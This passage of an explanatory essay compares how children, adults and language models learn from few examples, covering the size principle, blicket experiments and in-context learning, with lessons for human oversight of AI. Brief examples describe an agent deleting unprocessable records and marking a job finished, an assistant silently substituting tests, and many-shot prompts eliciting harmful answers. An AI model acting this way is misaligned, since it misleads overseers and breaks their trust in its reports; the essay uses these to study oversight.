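and the likelihood is zero if any example does not fit. They call this the size principle. Suppose "dog" covers ten times as many things as "Dalmatian". One Dalmatian then favours the narrow meaning by 10 to 1, and three favour it by 10 × 10 × 10, or 1,000 to 1. If the word meant "dog", it would be a suspicious coincidence for all three examples to be Dalmatians.

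These odds leave out the priors. Suppose the learner starts out thinking "dog" is 20 times as likely as "Dalmatian", because people more often call a dog "dog" than name its breed. After one Dalmatian, "dog" is still twice as likely. After three, "Dalmatian" is 50 times as likely. To decide whether a poodle is a fep, the learner adds up the probabilities of all the meanings that include poodles. If these two meanings are the only candidates, the total is 67% after one example and 2% after three. The numbers in this example are invented, but the adults' answers fell in a similar way, from 76% to 16%.

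The principle would be useless without priors. If every possible set of objects were an equally plausible meaning beforehand, the smallest set containing the examples would always be the most probable, and the learner would conclude that "fep" meant only those three toys.

How people get the examples also matters. In an earlier experiment, learners generalised more narrowly when a knowledgeable teacher had chosen the example. Lewis and Frank, in *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning*, repeated the experiment five times and found the same effect, but smaller.

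Researchers have also disputed the narrowing itself. Spencer, Perone and colleagues, in *Learning Words in Space and Time*, found that it reversed when the examples appeared one at a time, and attributed it to memory and attention. Lewis and Frank (2018), in *Still Suspicious*, then ran 12 experiments with 600 online participants. When the single-example questions came first, the narrowing was large (1.1 to 1.4 standard deviations), whether the examples appeared together or one at a time. When the three-example questions came first, it disappeared or slightly reversed, perhaps because people still had the earlier examples in mind. Goldberg, Emberson and Treves (2015), in *Experiments test whether sequential vs. simultaneous presentation (1) or identical exemplars (2)*, also found the narrowing with both kinds of presentation, in 511 online participants.

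The effect looks real in adults, but the size principle may not be the right explanation. Caplan (2025), in *Word learning as category formation*, reanalysed Lewis and Frank's data and found that people settled on broader meanings when examples appeared one at a time. The formula has no term for timing. Caplan also points out that in Spencer and colleagues' work the effect of six examples did not differ significantly from that of three, although the formula raises the odds of the narrower meaning from 1,000:1 to 1,000,000:1. This counts against the formula only if people were still unsure after three examples. In Caplan's own model, a learner builds one rough meaning from the most noticeable features and adjusts it as new examples arrive, without comparing every possible meaning.

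The evidence is less settled for children. In *Being Suspicious of Suspicious Coincidences*, Wang and Trueswell (2019) taught new words to 32 children aged three to five over a series of separate namings. The children strongly preferred the meaning "dog" even when a word had only named Dalmatians. They narrowed the meaning only when the words they were learning named different kinds of dog. In a second experiment, with 20 children, some narrowed it after just the hint "It's a kind of dog". Outside the puppet game, contrast may help a child learn a narrower meaning more than repetition does.

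### Where the priors come from

Some priors are learned. The philosopher Nelson Goodman used the word overhypothesis for a belief about what kinds of concept or pattern to expect. If you open several bags of marbles and find that each holds only one colour, though the colour differs from bag to bag, you learn to expect a single colour in each bag. When the first marble from a new bag is blue, you will then expect the rest to be blue.

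The trained toddlers learned in much the same way. Each category was like a bag, and they learned that the objects in it shared a shape. After that, they often needed only one example to learn a new name. Adults seem to have learned a further overhypothesis. When shown one Dalmatian with a new name, they extended the name to other kinds of dog much more often than children did. Xu and Tenenbaum suggest that long experience has taught adults that new names usually refer to categories at the level of "dog".

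Other priors may be innate. According to the theory of core knowledge, associated with the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, infants begin with specialised systems for objects, agents and number. They expect objects to hold together and to keep existing when out of sight, and agents to act towards goals. They can also tell quantities apart if they differ enough. A child who already sees whole objects has little reason to consider "the front half of a dog" as a possible concept.

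Smith and colleagues think word learning may not need built-in constraints. Their experiments show that children can learn one useful bias, toward shape, but don't settle whether a child must already perceive shape as a separate property before learning it. Gopnik (2020) argues in *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions* that elaborate built-in knowledge suits animals that mature quickly in predictable surroundings, such as chickens. She argues that humans have a long, protected childhood because they have to learn about a much wider range of situations. The dispute over how much is built in matters less for oversight than for the study of infants, because an adult overseer has both whatever evolution supplied and decades of learning.

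### Adults and Omniglot

The best-known test of one-shot learning in adults uses Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. In a 2015 study by Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum, participants saw one example of an unfamiliar character and had to find the same character, in someone else's handwriting, among 20 from the same alphabet.

| Learner (2015) | Errors |
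|---|---|
| People | 4.5% |
| Lake and colleagues' program | 3.3% |
| Neural network designed for one-shot comparison | 8.0% |
| Standard image-recognition network | 13.5% |

The program treated each character as a series of pen strokes. It had learned from 30 other alphabets which strokes are common and how they tend to join, so it too relied on overhypotheses. These figures are too old to be a guide to current models. Even then, people outperformed the neural networks but not the best program, which had been given a suitable way to describe letters.

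### What the few examples leave out

A child who correctly guesses what a new word means may not remember it. In *Fast mapping but poor retention by 24-month-old infants* (2008), two-year-olds were excellent at picking the object a new name referred to, but very poor at recalling the names five minutes later. They recalled the names better when an adult also named the object directly. In *Where's the Advantage?*, both children and adults soon forgot words they had worked out by elimination. *Neurophysiological evidence of single-shot semantic mapping in the developing brain* cites studies in which some three-year-olds retained a word for weeks or months after one exposure, as well as studies that found otherwise.

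Children also do a great deal of other learning before they see the few examples. Carey and Bartlett describe a dissertation by Mabel Rice on 11 children of about the same age who knew no colour words. On average, these children needed 85 trials to learn to say "red" and 52 to learn "green". Four of them still could not reliably tell the two apart after 1,000 more trials. Among the children who heard "chromium", those who knew only a few colour words did as well as those who knew nine or more. One example of a colour word seems to help a child only after they have grasped what a colour word is. *Brain-constrained neural modeling explains fast mapping of words to meaning* reports a similar result from a computer simulation of brain areas. Networks with earlier experience of the sounds and concepts linked them after 1 to 10 learning events, while networks without it needed 40 to 100.

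A fair comparison between children and language models would have to account for what each had already learned and how many words each had taken in.

Most of the children in these studies also came from similar backgrounds. Xu and Tenenbaum recruited theirs around Boston, and most were middle-class and non-Hispanic White. The adults they tested were students at MIT and Stanford. Online studies make it easier to recruit larger samples, and MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences reported in 2025 that one included 144 babies. But a larger sample of similar families would not show how far the results hold elsewhere. Smith and colleagues studied the shape bias in English, where shape is a good guide to most of the object names children learn first. Children who learn other languages may need different habits.

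### What an adult overseer would use

*Little evidence for Fast Mapping (FM) in adults*, a review, finds little sign that adults have a special process for remembering new words. Poor memory for new words matters little in oversight, because an overseer can write them down. The parts of children's concept learning that are useful to an overseer are the priors and the ability to notice a suspicious coincidence in the examples.

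Suppose a model misreads three invoices, all of them French, in a file where one invoice in ten is French. If the fault affected all invoices equally, the chance of all three being French would be 1 in 1,000, whereas a fault that affected only French invoices would make it certain. An overseer who notices this has a good idea of what to test next. But if a colleague had checked only French invoices, the pattern would be no evidence that the model reads the others correctly. The overseer therefore has to know how the examples were chosen, and contrasting cases, such as a few German invoices, may be more informative than another French one.

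Priors also helped in the goblin investigation described earlier. A person who sees the words "goblin" and "gremlin" is more likely to think of imaginary creatures than of words that start with g, and creatures turned out to be the right thing to look for.

The findings about children don't transfer directly to adult overseers, because adults search for explanations differently. Gopnik argues that children try out unusual ideas on little evidence, while adults stay closer to what they already believe. *The Sweet Spot*, another review, lists detecting causal relations among the tasks on which young children sometimes outperform adults. An adult's narrower search is faster when the answer is familiar, but an AI system may fail in ways that match no human category. For example, it might give worse answers whenever a prompt ends with an extra space. Under Bayes' rule, a hypothesis with a prior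 of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence, so an overseer who never considers the space could read hundreds of these failures without finding the cause.

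## How do children and adults work out what causes what?

An overseer who thinks of the extra space still has to find out whether it causes the bad answers. Prompts with a stray space might all come from one faulty program that also garbles the rest of the text. The overseer could check by adding a space to clean prompts and seeing whether the answers get worse. For about 25 years, psychologists have studied how children and adults solve such problems, often in experiments with a box that lights up.

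### The blicket task

In *Detecting blickets*, Gopnik and Sobel (2000) built a machine that lit up and played music when someone put certain objects, called blickets, on it. Children aged two, three and four watched some objects set off the machine and others not, then said which ones were blickets. In another task, the children heard which objects were blickets and predicted what each would do.

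In later versions of this blicket task, learners also have to work out the machine's rule. Under a disjunctive rule, any one blicket is enough to switch it on, just as either a burglar or the wind can set off an alarm. Under a conjunctive rule, all the blickets must be present together, just as a microwave must be plugged in and have its button pressed. An experimenter secretly controls the machine, so it can follow any rule the study needs.

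### Causes and interventions

*The development of human causal learning and reasoning* (Goddu and Gopnik, 2024) uses the interventionist view of causation, in which one thing causes another if changing the first would change the second. The change can be imaginary. The moon causes the tides because moving it would change them, even though nobody can move it. A dog that hears a key in the door can predict that its owner is about to come in without necessarily understanding what makes the door open.

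A causal Bayes net represents causal claims as a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, together with the probability of each event given its direct causes. *A Theory of Causal Learning in Children* (Gopnik, Glymour and colleagues, 2004) proposed these nets as an account of how children learn.

Suppose a company uses a model to answer letters, and the model makes more mistakes on long letters than on short ones. The length itself may cause the mistakes, or French customers may write longer letters and the model may be bad at French. The net for the second explanation has arrows from language to length and from language to mistakes, but none from length to mistakes. Say half the letters are French, 80% of French letters and 20% of English ones are long, and the model gets 30% of French letters and 5% of English ones wrong. The chance that a letter is French, long and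 answered wrongly is then 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.3, or 12%. Adding up such products gives the first row of the table.

| Share of letters answered wrongly | Long letters | Short letters |
|---|---|---|
| As the letters arrive | 25% | 10% |
| After someone sets each letter's length at random | 17.5% | 17.5% |

The second row shows an intervention in which someone pads or shortens letters without regard to their language, which amounts to deleting the arrow from language to length. The gap disappears. If length confused the model, some gap would remain, so length was not the cause. An overseer who only reads the letters as they arrive can't tell from the 25% and 10% figures which explanation is right.

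Young children learn about causes from actions before they learn about them from events that merely occur together. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (Yiu, Allen and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which two-year-olds saw a hand push a toy car into a block, which made a light come on. The children then pushed the car themselves to get the light. If the car had moved on its own, they looked towards the light when the car hit the block but didn't try pushing the car. Children start to work out what to do from such events at about age four.

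### Backwards blocking

Learners also have to revise what they think about one object when they learn something about another. Suppose two objects, A and B, switch on a machine together, and then A switches it on alone. People tend to become less confident that B works, even though nobody has tested B again. Psychologists call this backwards blocking.

Griffiths, Sobel and colleagues (2011), in *Bayes and blickets*, explain this causal reasoning with Bayes' rule. If one in six objects in a box works, the chance that neither of two objects, A and B, works is 5/6 × 5/6, or 25/36. The other starting probabilities follow in the same way. When the machine turns on if, and only if, at least one working object is on it, the learner uses each test to rule out the possibilities that don't fit the result, then scales up the rest until they add up to 1.

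| Which objects work | At first | After A and B together switch it on | After A alone switches it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 25/36 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A | 5/36 | 5/11 | 5/6 |
| Only B | 5/36 | 5/11 | 0 |
| Both | 1/36 | 1/11 | 1/6 |
| **Chance that B works** | **17%** | **55%** | **17%** |

The chance that B works ends up exactly where it started, because A's success fully explains why the pair worked, so the pair's result is no longer evidence for or against B. If a share ρ of objects work, the chance for B rises from ρ to 1/(2 − ρ), then falls back to ρ. If five objects in six work, it rises only from 83% to 86% before falling back, so there is hardly any blocking to see.

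Griffiths and colleagues tested this on 60 students, using a disguised coffee maker that supposedly detected "super lead" in pencils. Between two and ten of the first 12 pencils set off the detector, depending on the group. The students then rated two new pencils before and after each test. Their average ratings closely followed the formula's predictions, with a correlation of 0.97. In an earlier experiment, four-year-olds usually called B a blicket if ten of the 12 previous blocks had worked, but not if only two had. Three-year-olds did not make this distinction.

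Griffiths and colleagues ran a second experiment to test whether people do something like this calculation or simply fall back on how common blickets are when logic can't settle the matter. No pencil went on the detector alone. Pencils A and B set it off together, then A and C did. If one pencil in six is a super pencil, Bayes' rule gives A an 88% chance of being one and gives B and C 27% each. Twenty students rated A 6.7 on average and the other two 3.4, on a scale from 0 to 10. They got the order and the direction of each change right, but rated A lower than Bayes' rule implies.

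In both experiments the students knew that one super pencil was enough to set off the detector, and the detector never failed. Language models often give different answers to the same prompt, so an overseer can't assume that a result will repeat. Griffiths and colleagues extend the formula to unreliable machines. If each blicket fails to set off the machine one time in ten, and each object that isn't a blicket sets it off one time in ten, then after the same two tests there is an 84% chance that A is a blicket and a 23% chance that B is. The overseer would have to repeat the tests to become as sure as the students were.

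### When no single object is enough

People usually have to work out the rule as well. Lucas, Bridgers and colleagues (2014), in *When children are better (or at least more open-minded) learners than adults*, showed four-year-olds and undergraduates a machine that followed one rule or the other. In the conjunctive version, blocks A, B and C each failed alone, and only A and C together switched the machine on. Participants then saw three new blocks:

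1. D failed three times on its own.
2. E failed once on its own.
3. D and F together switched on the machine.

If one blicket is enough, F must be a blicket and D can't be. If it takes two, both are blickets. How people classify D therefore shows which rule they are assuming.

After conjunctive training, 63% of the children called D a blicket the first time they were asked, compared with 22% of the adults. In a second experiment with slightly different tests, the figures were 92% of 25 children and 25% of 28 adults. After disjunctive training, both age groups mostly rejected D.

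The children accepted E less often than D, so they were not just saying yes to everything. People's actions also matched their answers, which suggests that the adults were not just using the word "blicket" more strictly. When asked to make the machine go after conjunctive training, 21 of the 25 children chose several blocks, while 18 of the 28 adults chose only one. Adults also had difficulty when the task didn't involve a machine. Lucas and colleagues gave 27 other students the same pattern of evidence about flowers that made a toy bear sneeze, and none said that the flower in D's place was one of the causes.

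Lucas and colleagues attribute this to different priors. The adults' answers fitted those of a learner who is almost certain that one blicket is enough, while the children's fitted those of a learner open to many rules. Or both groups may start with the same beliefs, with children needing less evidence to adopt a new idea. These experiments can't separate the two explanations. Either way, the adults discounted what they had just seen. A and C had activated the machine together but not separately, which couldn't happen if one blicket were reliably enough.

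In *Changes in cognitive flexibility and hypothesis search across human life history*, Gopnik, O'Grady and colleagues (2017) tested the ages in between by giving the same task to 266 children aged six to 14. About a third of them saw the conjunctive training.

| Age | Called D a blicket after conjunctive training |
|---|---|
| 4 | 92% |
| 6–7 | 56% |
| 9–11 | 60% |
| 12–14 | 28% |
| Adults | 25% |

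The figures for four-year-olds and adults come from the second experiment by Lucas and colleagues, so the table doesn't repeat the comparison between them. Wente and colleagues (2017) noted that the children in such studies all came from similar, fairly well-off families. According to Gopnik, the pattern also appeared among low-income children and adults in Peru and among low-income children in Head Start, an American preschool programme.

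The decline varies by subject. In another task, participants had to explain why dolls played on a toy or avoided it. Adults tended to mention the doll's personality even when the evidence pointed to the toy, for example when every doll avoided the same trampoline. Children aged 12 to 14 were better than adults at accepting the toy as the reason. These children had also started with a strong preference for personality explanations, so knowing more doesn't always make people less flexible.

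This research is famous for showing how flexible children are, but overseers are adults, so the results are better evidence of what an overseer is likely to miss than of a human strength that oversight can use. Suppose a model reveals customers' addresses only when a prompt contains both a table and a request for a translation. An adult who expects a single cause might test tables and translations separately, see no leak either time, and conclude that neither causes it. Most four-year-olds in these experiments would have considered the combination, but they could not supervise a language model, and Gopnik notes that adults almost always outperform children on laboratory tasks.

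### What people choose to try

In the studies so far, learners mostly watched while someone else decided what to put on the machine. When children can explore for themselves, they seem to look for the evidence they lack. In *Serious Fun* (2007), Laura Schulz and Elizabeth Bonawitz showed preschoolers a box with two levers and two toys that popped up. Some children saw each lever work separately. Others saw both levers go down at once and both toys appear, so they couldn't tell which lever did what. The children could then play with this box or a new one. Those who had seen the levers work separately spent more time with the new box, while the others kept exploring the old one.

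Adults may stop exploring too soon. Gopnik describes a task in which people chose whether to put blocks on a machine, knowing that some would earn a reward and others would bring a loss. The outcome depended on a combination of features. For instance, black striped blocks might bring a loss, while white striped and black spotted ones earned a reward. After one loss, adults concluded that a single feature was to blame, such as being black, and avoided every block that had it. They never saw the black spotted blocks earn a reward, so they never learned the rule. Preschoolers kept trying all the blocks and learned the rule, though they took some losses along the way. An overseer who blocks a whole class of prompts after one bad answer could miss the real cause in the same way.

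Yiu and colleagues suggest that people look for control. They borrow the concept of empowerment from AI research. An agent has a lot of empowerment if it can bring about many different outcomes and each of its actions reliably leads to a particular one. A dimmer gives more empowerment than a light switch because it offers more levels of brightness. A dial that sets the brightness at random gives less than the switch, even though it also produces more levels.

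They tested this with three imaginary machines that turned one star into another. Each had a large, a medium and a small slot:

- One machine always made stars of the same size, whichever slot someone used.
- One made a large star from the large slot, a medium star from the medium slot and a small star from the small slot.
- One made stars of random sizes.

The usual measure is mutual information, which is how much you learn about the outcome from knowing the action. If someone uses the three slots equally often, the second machine scores log₂(3), or about 1.6 bits. The other two score zero, one because its outcome never changes and the other because the choice of slot doesn't affect the outcome.

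Eighty children aged five to ten and 120 adults watched the machines work. Each machine then gained an extra-small slot, and participants had to make a star smaller than any they had seen. The right choice was the new slot on the second machine, which 46% of the children and 81% of the adults picked. When asked which machine they would keep for making new things, 49% of the children and 75% of the adults chose the second machine. The children had no clear favourite when asked which they would keep for play.

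In a second study, each machine let people control either the size or the brightness of a star, while the other feature varied at random. Participants chose which slots to use, and to make an extra-large star they had to ignore the random changes in brightness and find the right slot out of eight. Of the 66 children, 45% succeeded, compared with 63% of the 60 adults. Adults were better than children at separating what they could control from noise, even though they are worse at considering conjunctive rules. Both abilities are relevant to an overseer who rewords a prompt and has to decide whether the new wording or chance changed the answer.

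### Running one's own tests

Are adults really bad at conjunctive rules, or do they just learn poorly from evidence that somebody else picked? Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, put this question to 306 adults aged 22 to 35, and also gave the task to language models. They renamed the blickets "nexioms" in case anyone knew the earlier research. Each person faced four objects and a machine that followed a disjunctive or a conjunctive rule. There were three groups of 102:

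- Active explorers tested any objects they liked, in any combination, and stopped when they were ready.
- Passive observers each watched the tests and results of one active explorer.
- Passive proposers chose tests of their own, but saw the results of an active explorer's tests instead.

Everyone then had to say which objects were nexioms. They learned only afterwards that there were two possible rules, and then chose between them. Half of each group, 51 people, had a conjunctive machine.

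| Conjunctive machine | Picked exactly the right objects | Chose the right rule |
|---|---|---|
| Active explorers | 69% | 82% |
| Passive observers | 45% | 69% |
| Passive proposers | 12% | 57% |

Observers saw the same results as the explorers they were paired with, so better evidence can't explain the difference between the groups. Samiei and colleagues think explorers do better because they can test the ideas they already have in mind. For example, an observer may be wondering about object 3 while the explorer is testing objects 1 and 2. The explorers' advantage is clearer for the objects than for the rule, where a gap of seven people out of 51 could be chance.

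The proposers did little better than guessing. Picking one of the 16 possible sets of objects at random would be right 6% of the time, and assuming there were two nexioms and picking a random pair would be right 17% of the time. Thinking up tests is evidently not enough without seeing their results. It is unclear why the proposers did so much worse than people who only watched, but they may have read the results as answers to their own tests. If a proposer asks to test objects 1 and 2 and sees the machine light up because someone else tested 2 and 4, the result is worse than no evidence. Samiei and colleagues don't make clear whether proposers could see which objects the other person had used.

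Conjunctive machines were harder even for explorers. Of the 51 explorers with a disjunctive machine, 48 got both the objects and the rule right, compared with 34 of the 51 with a conjunctive one. Explorers with a conjunctive machine also needed more tests, 9.6 on average instead of 6.4. If objects 2 and 4 are the nexioms and the rule is disjunctive, trying each object alone identifies both the objects and the rule in four tests. If the rule is conjunctive, the machine stays off in all four tests, and 11 sets of two or more objects remain possible. Four more tests are then enough if each one puts on all the objects except a different one, because the machine stays off only when 2 or 4 is missing. Explorers who solved the conjunctive machine completely made 11.2 tests on average, more than the 9.6 for the whole group, which suggests that some of the others gave up too early.

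These adults did much better than those in the earlier experiments, but perhaps not only because they ran their own tests. Even the observers chose the conjunctive rule 69% of the time. They had seen a longer and more varied series of tests than the students in 2014, and they had just read that such a rule was possible. A reminder that causes can work in combination is easy to give and may help an overseer too, although this study did not test the reminder by itself.

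Many plans for oversight would put people in the observer's position, reading the record of what an AI agent tried as it investigated a fault. The person would probably understand the fault better if they could choose some of the tests and see each result. An assistant can still run the tests, as Codex did in the goblin investigation, as long as it runs the ones the person asked for. If it substitutes a similar test without saying so and reports only the outcome, the person is in much the same position as the proposers. It is uncertain how much choosing the tests would help with a real model, because these adults had only four objects to try, and a prompt can vary in far more ways than anyone could test by hand.

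## How do language models learn from examples in their context?

A language model can also work out an unfamiliar rule from a handful of cases. Suppose a prompt reads:

4+3=8, 3+2=6, 6+0=7, 3+3=7, 1+0=

Each answer is one more than the true sum. A model that has picked up the rule will write 2 instead of the true sum, 1. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) gave six fairly small models prompts like this, with numbers up to 999. They left out cases where the right answer had already appeared in the examples, so copying couldn't help. All six models did better with more examples, and the best two were almost always right after eight.

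In-context learning happens when a model improves at a task by using material in its prompt or conversation, with no change to its weights. The weights are the billions of numbers set during training, and they hold everything the model has kept from it, including ordinary addition. Only the model's working state changes. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, and revises it layer by layer. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens. This lets the model use the four examples as well as its weights when it reaches the last equals sign. If someone deletes the examples and runs the model again, it will write 1.

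### Heads that copy and heads that carry a task

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) proposed that much of language models' ability to learn from context comes from a simple kind of copying. Suppose the name "Priya Okonkwo" appears in a story, and "Priya" appears again later. One attention head marks each token with the token before it, so "Okonkwo" is marked "Priya". A second, called the induction head, finds the token marked "Priya" and predicts "Okonkwo". In small models, these heads formed during training at the same time as the models became much better at using context, and removing the heads reduced that improvement.

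Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) showed that predicting later tokens better is a different skill from learning a task from examples. They studied 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters and compared induction heads with function vector heads, which produce a compact summary of the task. If researchers add that summary to the model's computation, the model can do the task without examples.

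Disabling the function vector heads sharply reduced accuracy on prompts with ten examples. In models above a billion parameters, disabling induction heads did about as little harm as disabling random heads, as long as the researchers left intact the heads that did both jobs. Many function vector heads had been induction heads earlier in training. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that learning to copy, as induction heads do, helps models develop the more abstract mechanism.

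Ye and colleagues traced how one model, Gemma-2, follows the off-by-one rule. In the example "1+1=3", the model predicts 2 after the equals sign, but the next token is 3. One group of heads detects this mismatch. When the model reaches a new sum, a second group retrieves the mismatch and adds one to the usual answer, and a third group seems to determine the output. The heads in the second group do different parts of this step. For example, one makes the next number up more likely, while another makes the ordinary answer less likely. With 16 examples, the model got 86% of small sums right under the off-by-one rule. After the researchers disabled six heads in the second group, it gave the ordinary answer to every sum. The same mechanism helps the model add in base 8 and shift letters in a simple cipher.

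Other researchers have found heads that copy whole concepts (*The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, 2025) and heads that follow abstract patterns (*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, 2025). Copying seems to be one of several related mechanisms. Most of this evidence comes from models far smaller than those in use in late 2026. The importance of each kind of head changed with model size even among the 12 models that Yin and Steinhardt compared.

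### Weighing up possible tasks

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2022), by Sang Michael Xie and colleagues, argues that a model learns from the examples in a prompt by inferring the task they share. The model would learn to make such inferences in training, because every training document has an underlying theme and inferring it helps predict the next word. For example, the next word of a biography is easier to predict if the model infers that the text is a biography. Xie and colleagues proved that this works for certain artificial documents, and small models trained on such documents did learn in context.

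Bayes' rule shows how a few examples could outweigh a model's training on normal addition. Suppose one training document in a million uses the off-by-one rule, and the rest use normal addition but have enough typing errors that 1% of sums are exactly one too high. The odds start at about a million to one against the off-by-one rule, and each example that fits it multiplies its odds by 100. After three examples the two rules are equally likely, and after four the off-by-one rule is favored 100 to 1. These numbers are invented, and real models switch more gradually. After four examples, Gemma-2 gave the correct off-by-one answer to small sums 33% of the time.

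The account seems to imply that a model can only choose among tasks it met in training, since any other task would have a prior of zero. The essay *What cognitive science can learn from AI* describes an experiment by Allan Raventós, Mansheej Paul and colleagues that suggests otherwise. They trained models to fit lines to data and varied how many different lines appeared in training. When there were few lines, the models acted as if no others existed. Above a certain number, they switched quite suddenly to treating every line as possible, including lines they had never seen.

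Models can still fall well short of ideal Bayesian learners. *LatentGym* (Mittal, Castellani and colleagues, 2026) describes a series of guessing games where the model must find a number from 1 to 1,000. The number is always 137 or 793, but nobody tells the model. Binary search takes about nine or ten guesses, while a player who has noticed the pattern needs one or two. Once both numbers have come up, the chance that the next would match one of them by luck is 1 in 500, so repeated matches soon become a suspicious coincidence, like the one people notice with three Dalmatians. Across seven types of game, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash could fail to adapt even when the pattern was simple. They sometimes didn't look for a pattern, or recognised it but didn't act on it reliably. If the prompt described the pattern, they could rely on it so heavily that they played worse.

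### A training run that leaves no trace

Johannes von Oswald and colleagues, in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2023), linked attention to gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training. Take the rule y = w × x, with two examples: 1 gives 3, and 2 gives 6. A learner who starts with w = 0 and takes one step of size 0.2 to reduce the squared error arrives at

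w = 0.2 × (1 × 3 + 2 × 6) = 3

and predicts 12 for a new input of 4. The learner can get the same prediction without ever working out w:

prediction = 0.2 × (3 × (1 × 4) + 6 × (2 × 4)) = 12

Each example's answer, 3 or 6, now counts in proportion to the product of its input and the new input. An attention head does something similar when it weighs earlier tokens by how well they match the current one. Von Oswald and colleagues showed that a simplified attention layer can carry out this step exactly, and that small models trained on such problems learn to behave almost as if they were carrying it out.

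The proof covers simplified attention and problems with numbers, so it doesn't show how a chatbot learns a company's style from five letters. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that the model's summary of a task is a weighted sum of the examples, much like w above. But *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) found that this summary doesn't simply build up step by step, and that models spread it more widely when a task has several parts.

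These accounts are compatible. Bayes' rule describes which answer the examples support, gradient descent is one way to compute that answer, and attention heads carry out the computation.

### The training data that make it appear

Whether next-token prediction produces a model that learns from examples in its context depends partly on the training data. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), Stephanie Chan and colleagues trained models on the handwritten Omniglot characters and varied how often each one appeared. The models learned in context when characters appeared in bursts and when there were very many characters, most of them rare. When the same few characters recurred, the models tended to store their labels in the weights instead. Ordinary language is both bursty and full of rare words. A surname may appear repeatedly in one news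 story and never again, so a model can predict that story better if it learns the name from context.

Variety also matters for causal learning. *What cognitive science can learn from AI* describes a study in which artificial agents had a strategy for finding causes but could apply it to new kinds of causal structure only if they had trained on enough different kinds. Developers can train directly for this kind of adaptation. Mittal and colleagues rewarded a model for its results over a whole series of related games, and it became better at using patterns in games it had not trained on.

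In-context learning also used to require a large model. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), it first appeared in models with about 100 billion parameters, and the threshold has been falling since. The models that learned the off-by-one rule had 7 to 14 billion parameters.

### Do examples teach a task or point to one?

*Agentic Large Language Models* describes examples as a way to activate the right part of what the model already knows. The best-known evidence for this view is *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), in which Sewon Min and colleagues gave 12 models examples with random labels, so a glowing film review might be labelled "negative". On a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks, the models did almost as well as with correct labels. They could already tell a good review from a bad one, and the examples mainly showed them what kind of text to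 expect, which labels to choose from and how to format the answer.

Random labels do little harm when the model already knows the task, but no model could learn the off-by-one rule from sums with random answers. Work with longer prompts has also weakened the case that examples only point the model to a task it already knows. Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues, in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024), found that hundreds or thousands of examples could override habits from training, such as the usual meaning of a label. In the same year, Cem Anil and colleagues at Anthropic showed that a prompt with hundreds of invented exchanges, each with a harmful answer, could lead a model to give harmful answers.

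Researchers have since tested models on rules that are unlikely to appear in any training text. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described invented languages with unusual features to several older models, including GPT-4o, without giving examples. For every rule, at least one model clearly followed it, and some translations matched the answer key exactly. Copying familiar word patterns would have produced wrong answers. This is good evidence that models can use a new rule when someone states it, though it doesn't test whether they can discover one.

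*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test. Experts wrote 500 sets of material that models could not have learned in training, such as the legal system of a fictional country or the manual for an imaginary fleet of drones. They then wrote 1,899 tasks that depend on this material. The best of ten models, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of the tasks when given the material, while a model tested without it solved less than 1%.

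That figure is low partly because a model had to meet every requirement of a task, and tasks had 16.6 requirements on average. If a model met each requirement 92% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would meet all of them only about 25% of the time. In one case, a user asked for an urgent drone delivery and told the model to call a function that would skip the safety checks. Gemini 3 Pro detected that the manual contained no such function, but then wrote a plan that left out the required request for airspace, the drone's number and the destination.

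The models did worst, at 11.8% on average, on tasks where they had to find a pattern in data or work inside a simulated environment. Such tasks are a small part of *CL-bench*. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced the tasks' requirements back to the material and found that 71.6% were stated outright and only 2.0% were implicit in an example. *CL-bench* therefore mostly measures how carefully a model reads and applies new rules. The models tested are also about a year old, and a low score doesn't prove that people would do better.

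Examples can evidently show a model which familiar task to do and also teach it an unfamiliar one, usually by getting it to rearrange familiar parts. Gemma-2 learned the off-by-one rule by adding one step to its existing method of addition. Similarly, children need an idea of what a colour word is before hearing "chromium" once can help them.

The difference matters when someone uses a model as a monitor. Suppose an overseer finds three cases in which an agent deleted the records it could not process and then marked the job as finished, and puts them in the monitor's prompt. The monitor might learn that exact fault, or it might learn a more familiar pattern, such as deleting any records, and flag every routine clean-up. As with the French invoices, contrasting cases would help, so the overseer should add a few harmless deletions, labelled as harmless.

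### What written reasoning adds

A model puts each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can work out before it answers. If it writes out its reasoning first, each line becomes part of the context and later lines can build on it. Chain-of-thought prompting originally encouraged this by giving the model examples that included worked-out reasoning steps. Telling the model to reason step by step often worked too, and current models commonly do so without being asked.

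In the prompt at the start of this section, the first two sums also fit the rule "double the first number", since 4 gives 8 and 3 gives 6. A model that writes this guess down can test it on the third sum, where 6 gives 7 instead of 12, and try another rule. A person can also read the guess and check it against new cases.

Reasoning helps less when the model has overlooked something. On *CL-bench*, GPT-5.1 solved 21.2% of tasks with little reasoning and 23.7% with a lot. The gain was larger, 5.9 points, for tasks based on experimental data, where a model has to try out explanations. With more reasoning, GPT-5.2 gained almost nothing on some kinds of task and did worse on others. More than half of GPT-5.1's failures involved material that it had ignored, and longer reasoning doesn't help if it still leaves that material out.

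### Two ways to count experience

Michael Frank, in *Bridging the Data Gap Between Children and Large Language Models* (2023), estimated that models receive 10,000 to 100,000 times as much language as a child. A child who hears 10 million words a year has heard 50 million by the age of five. A model trained on 10 trillion words has received 200,000 times as many.

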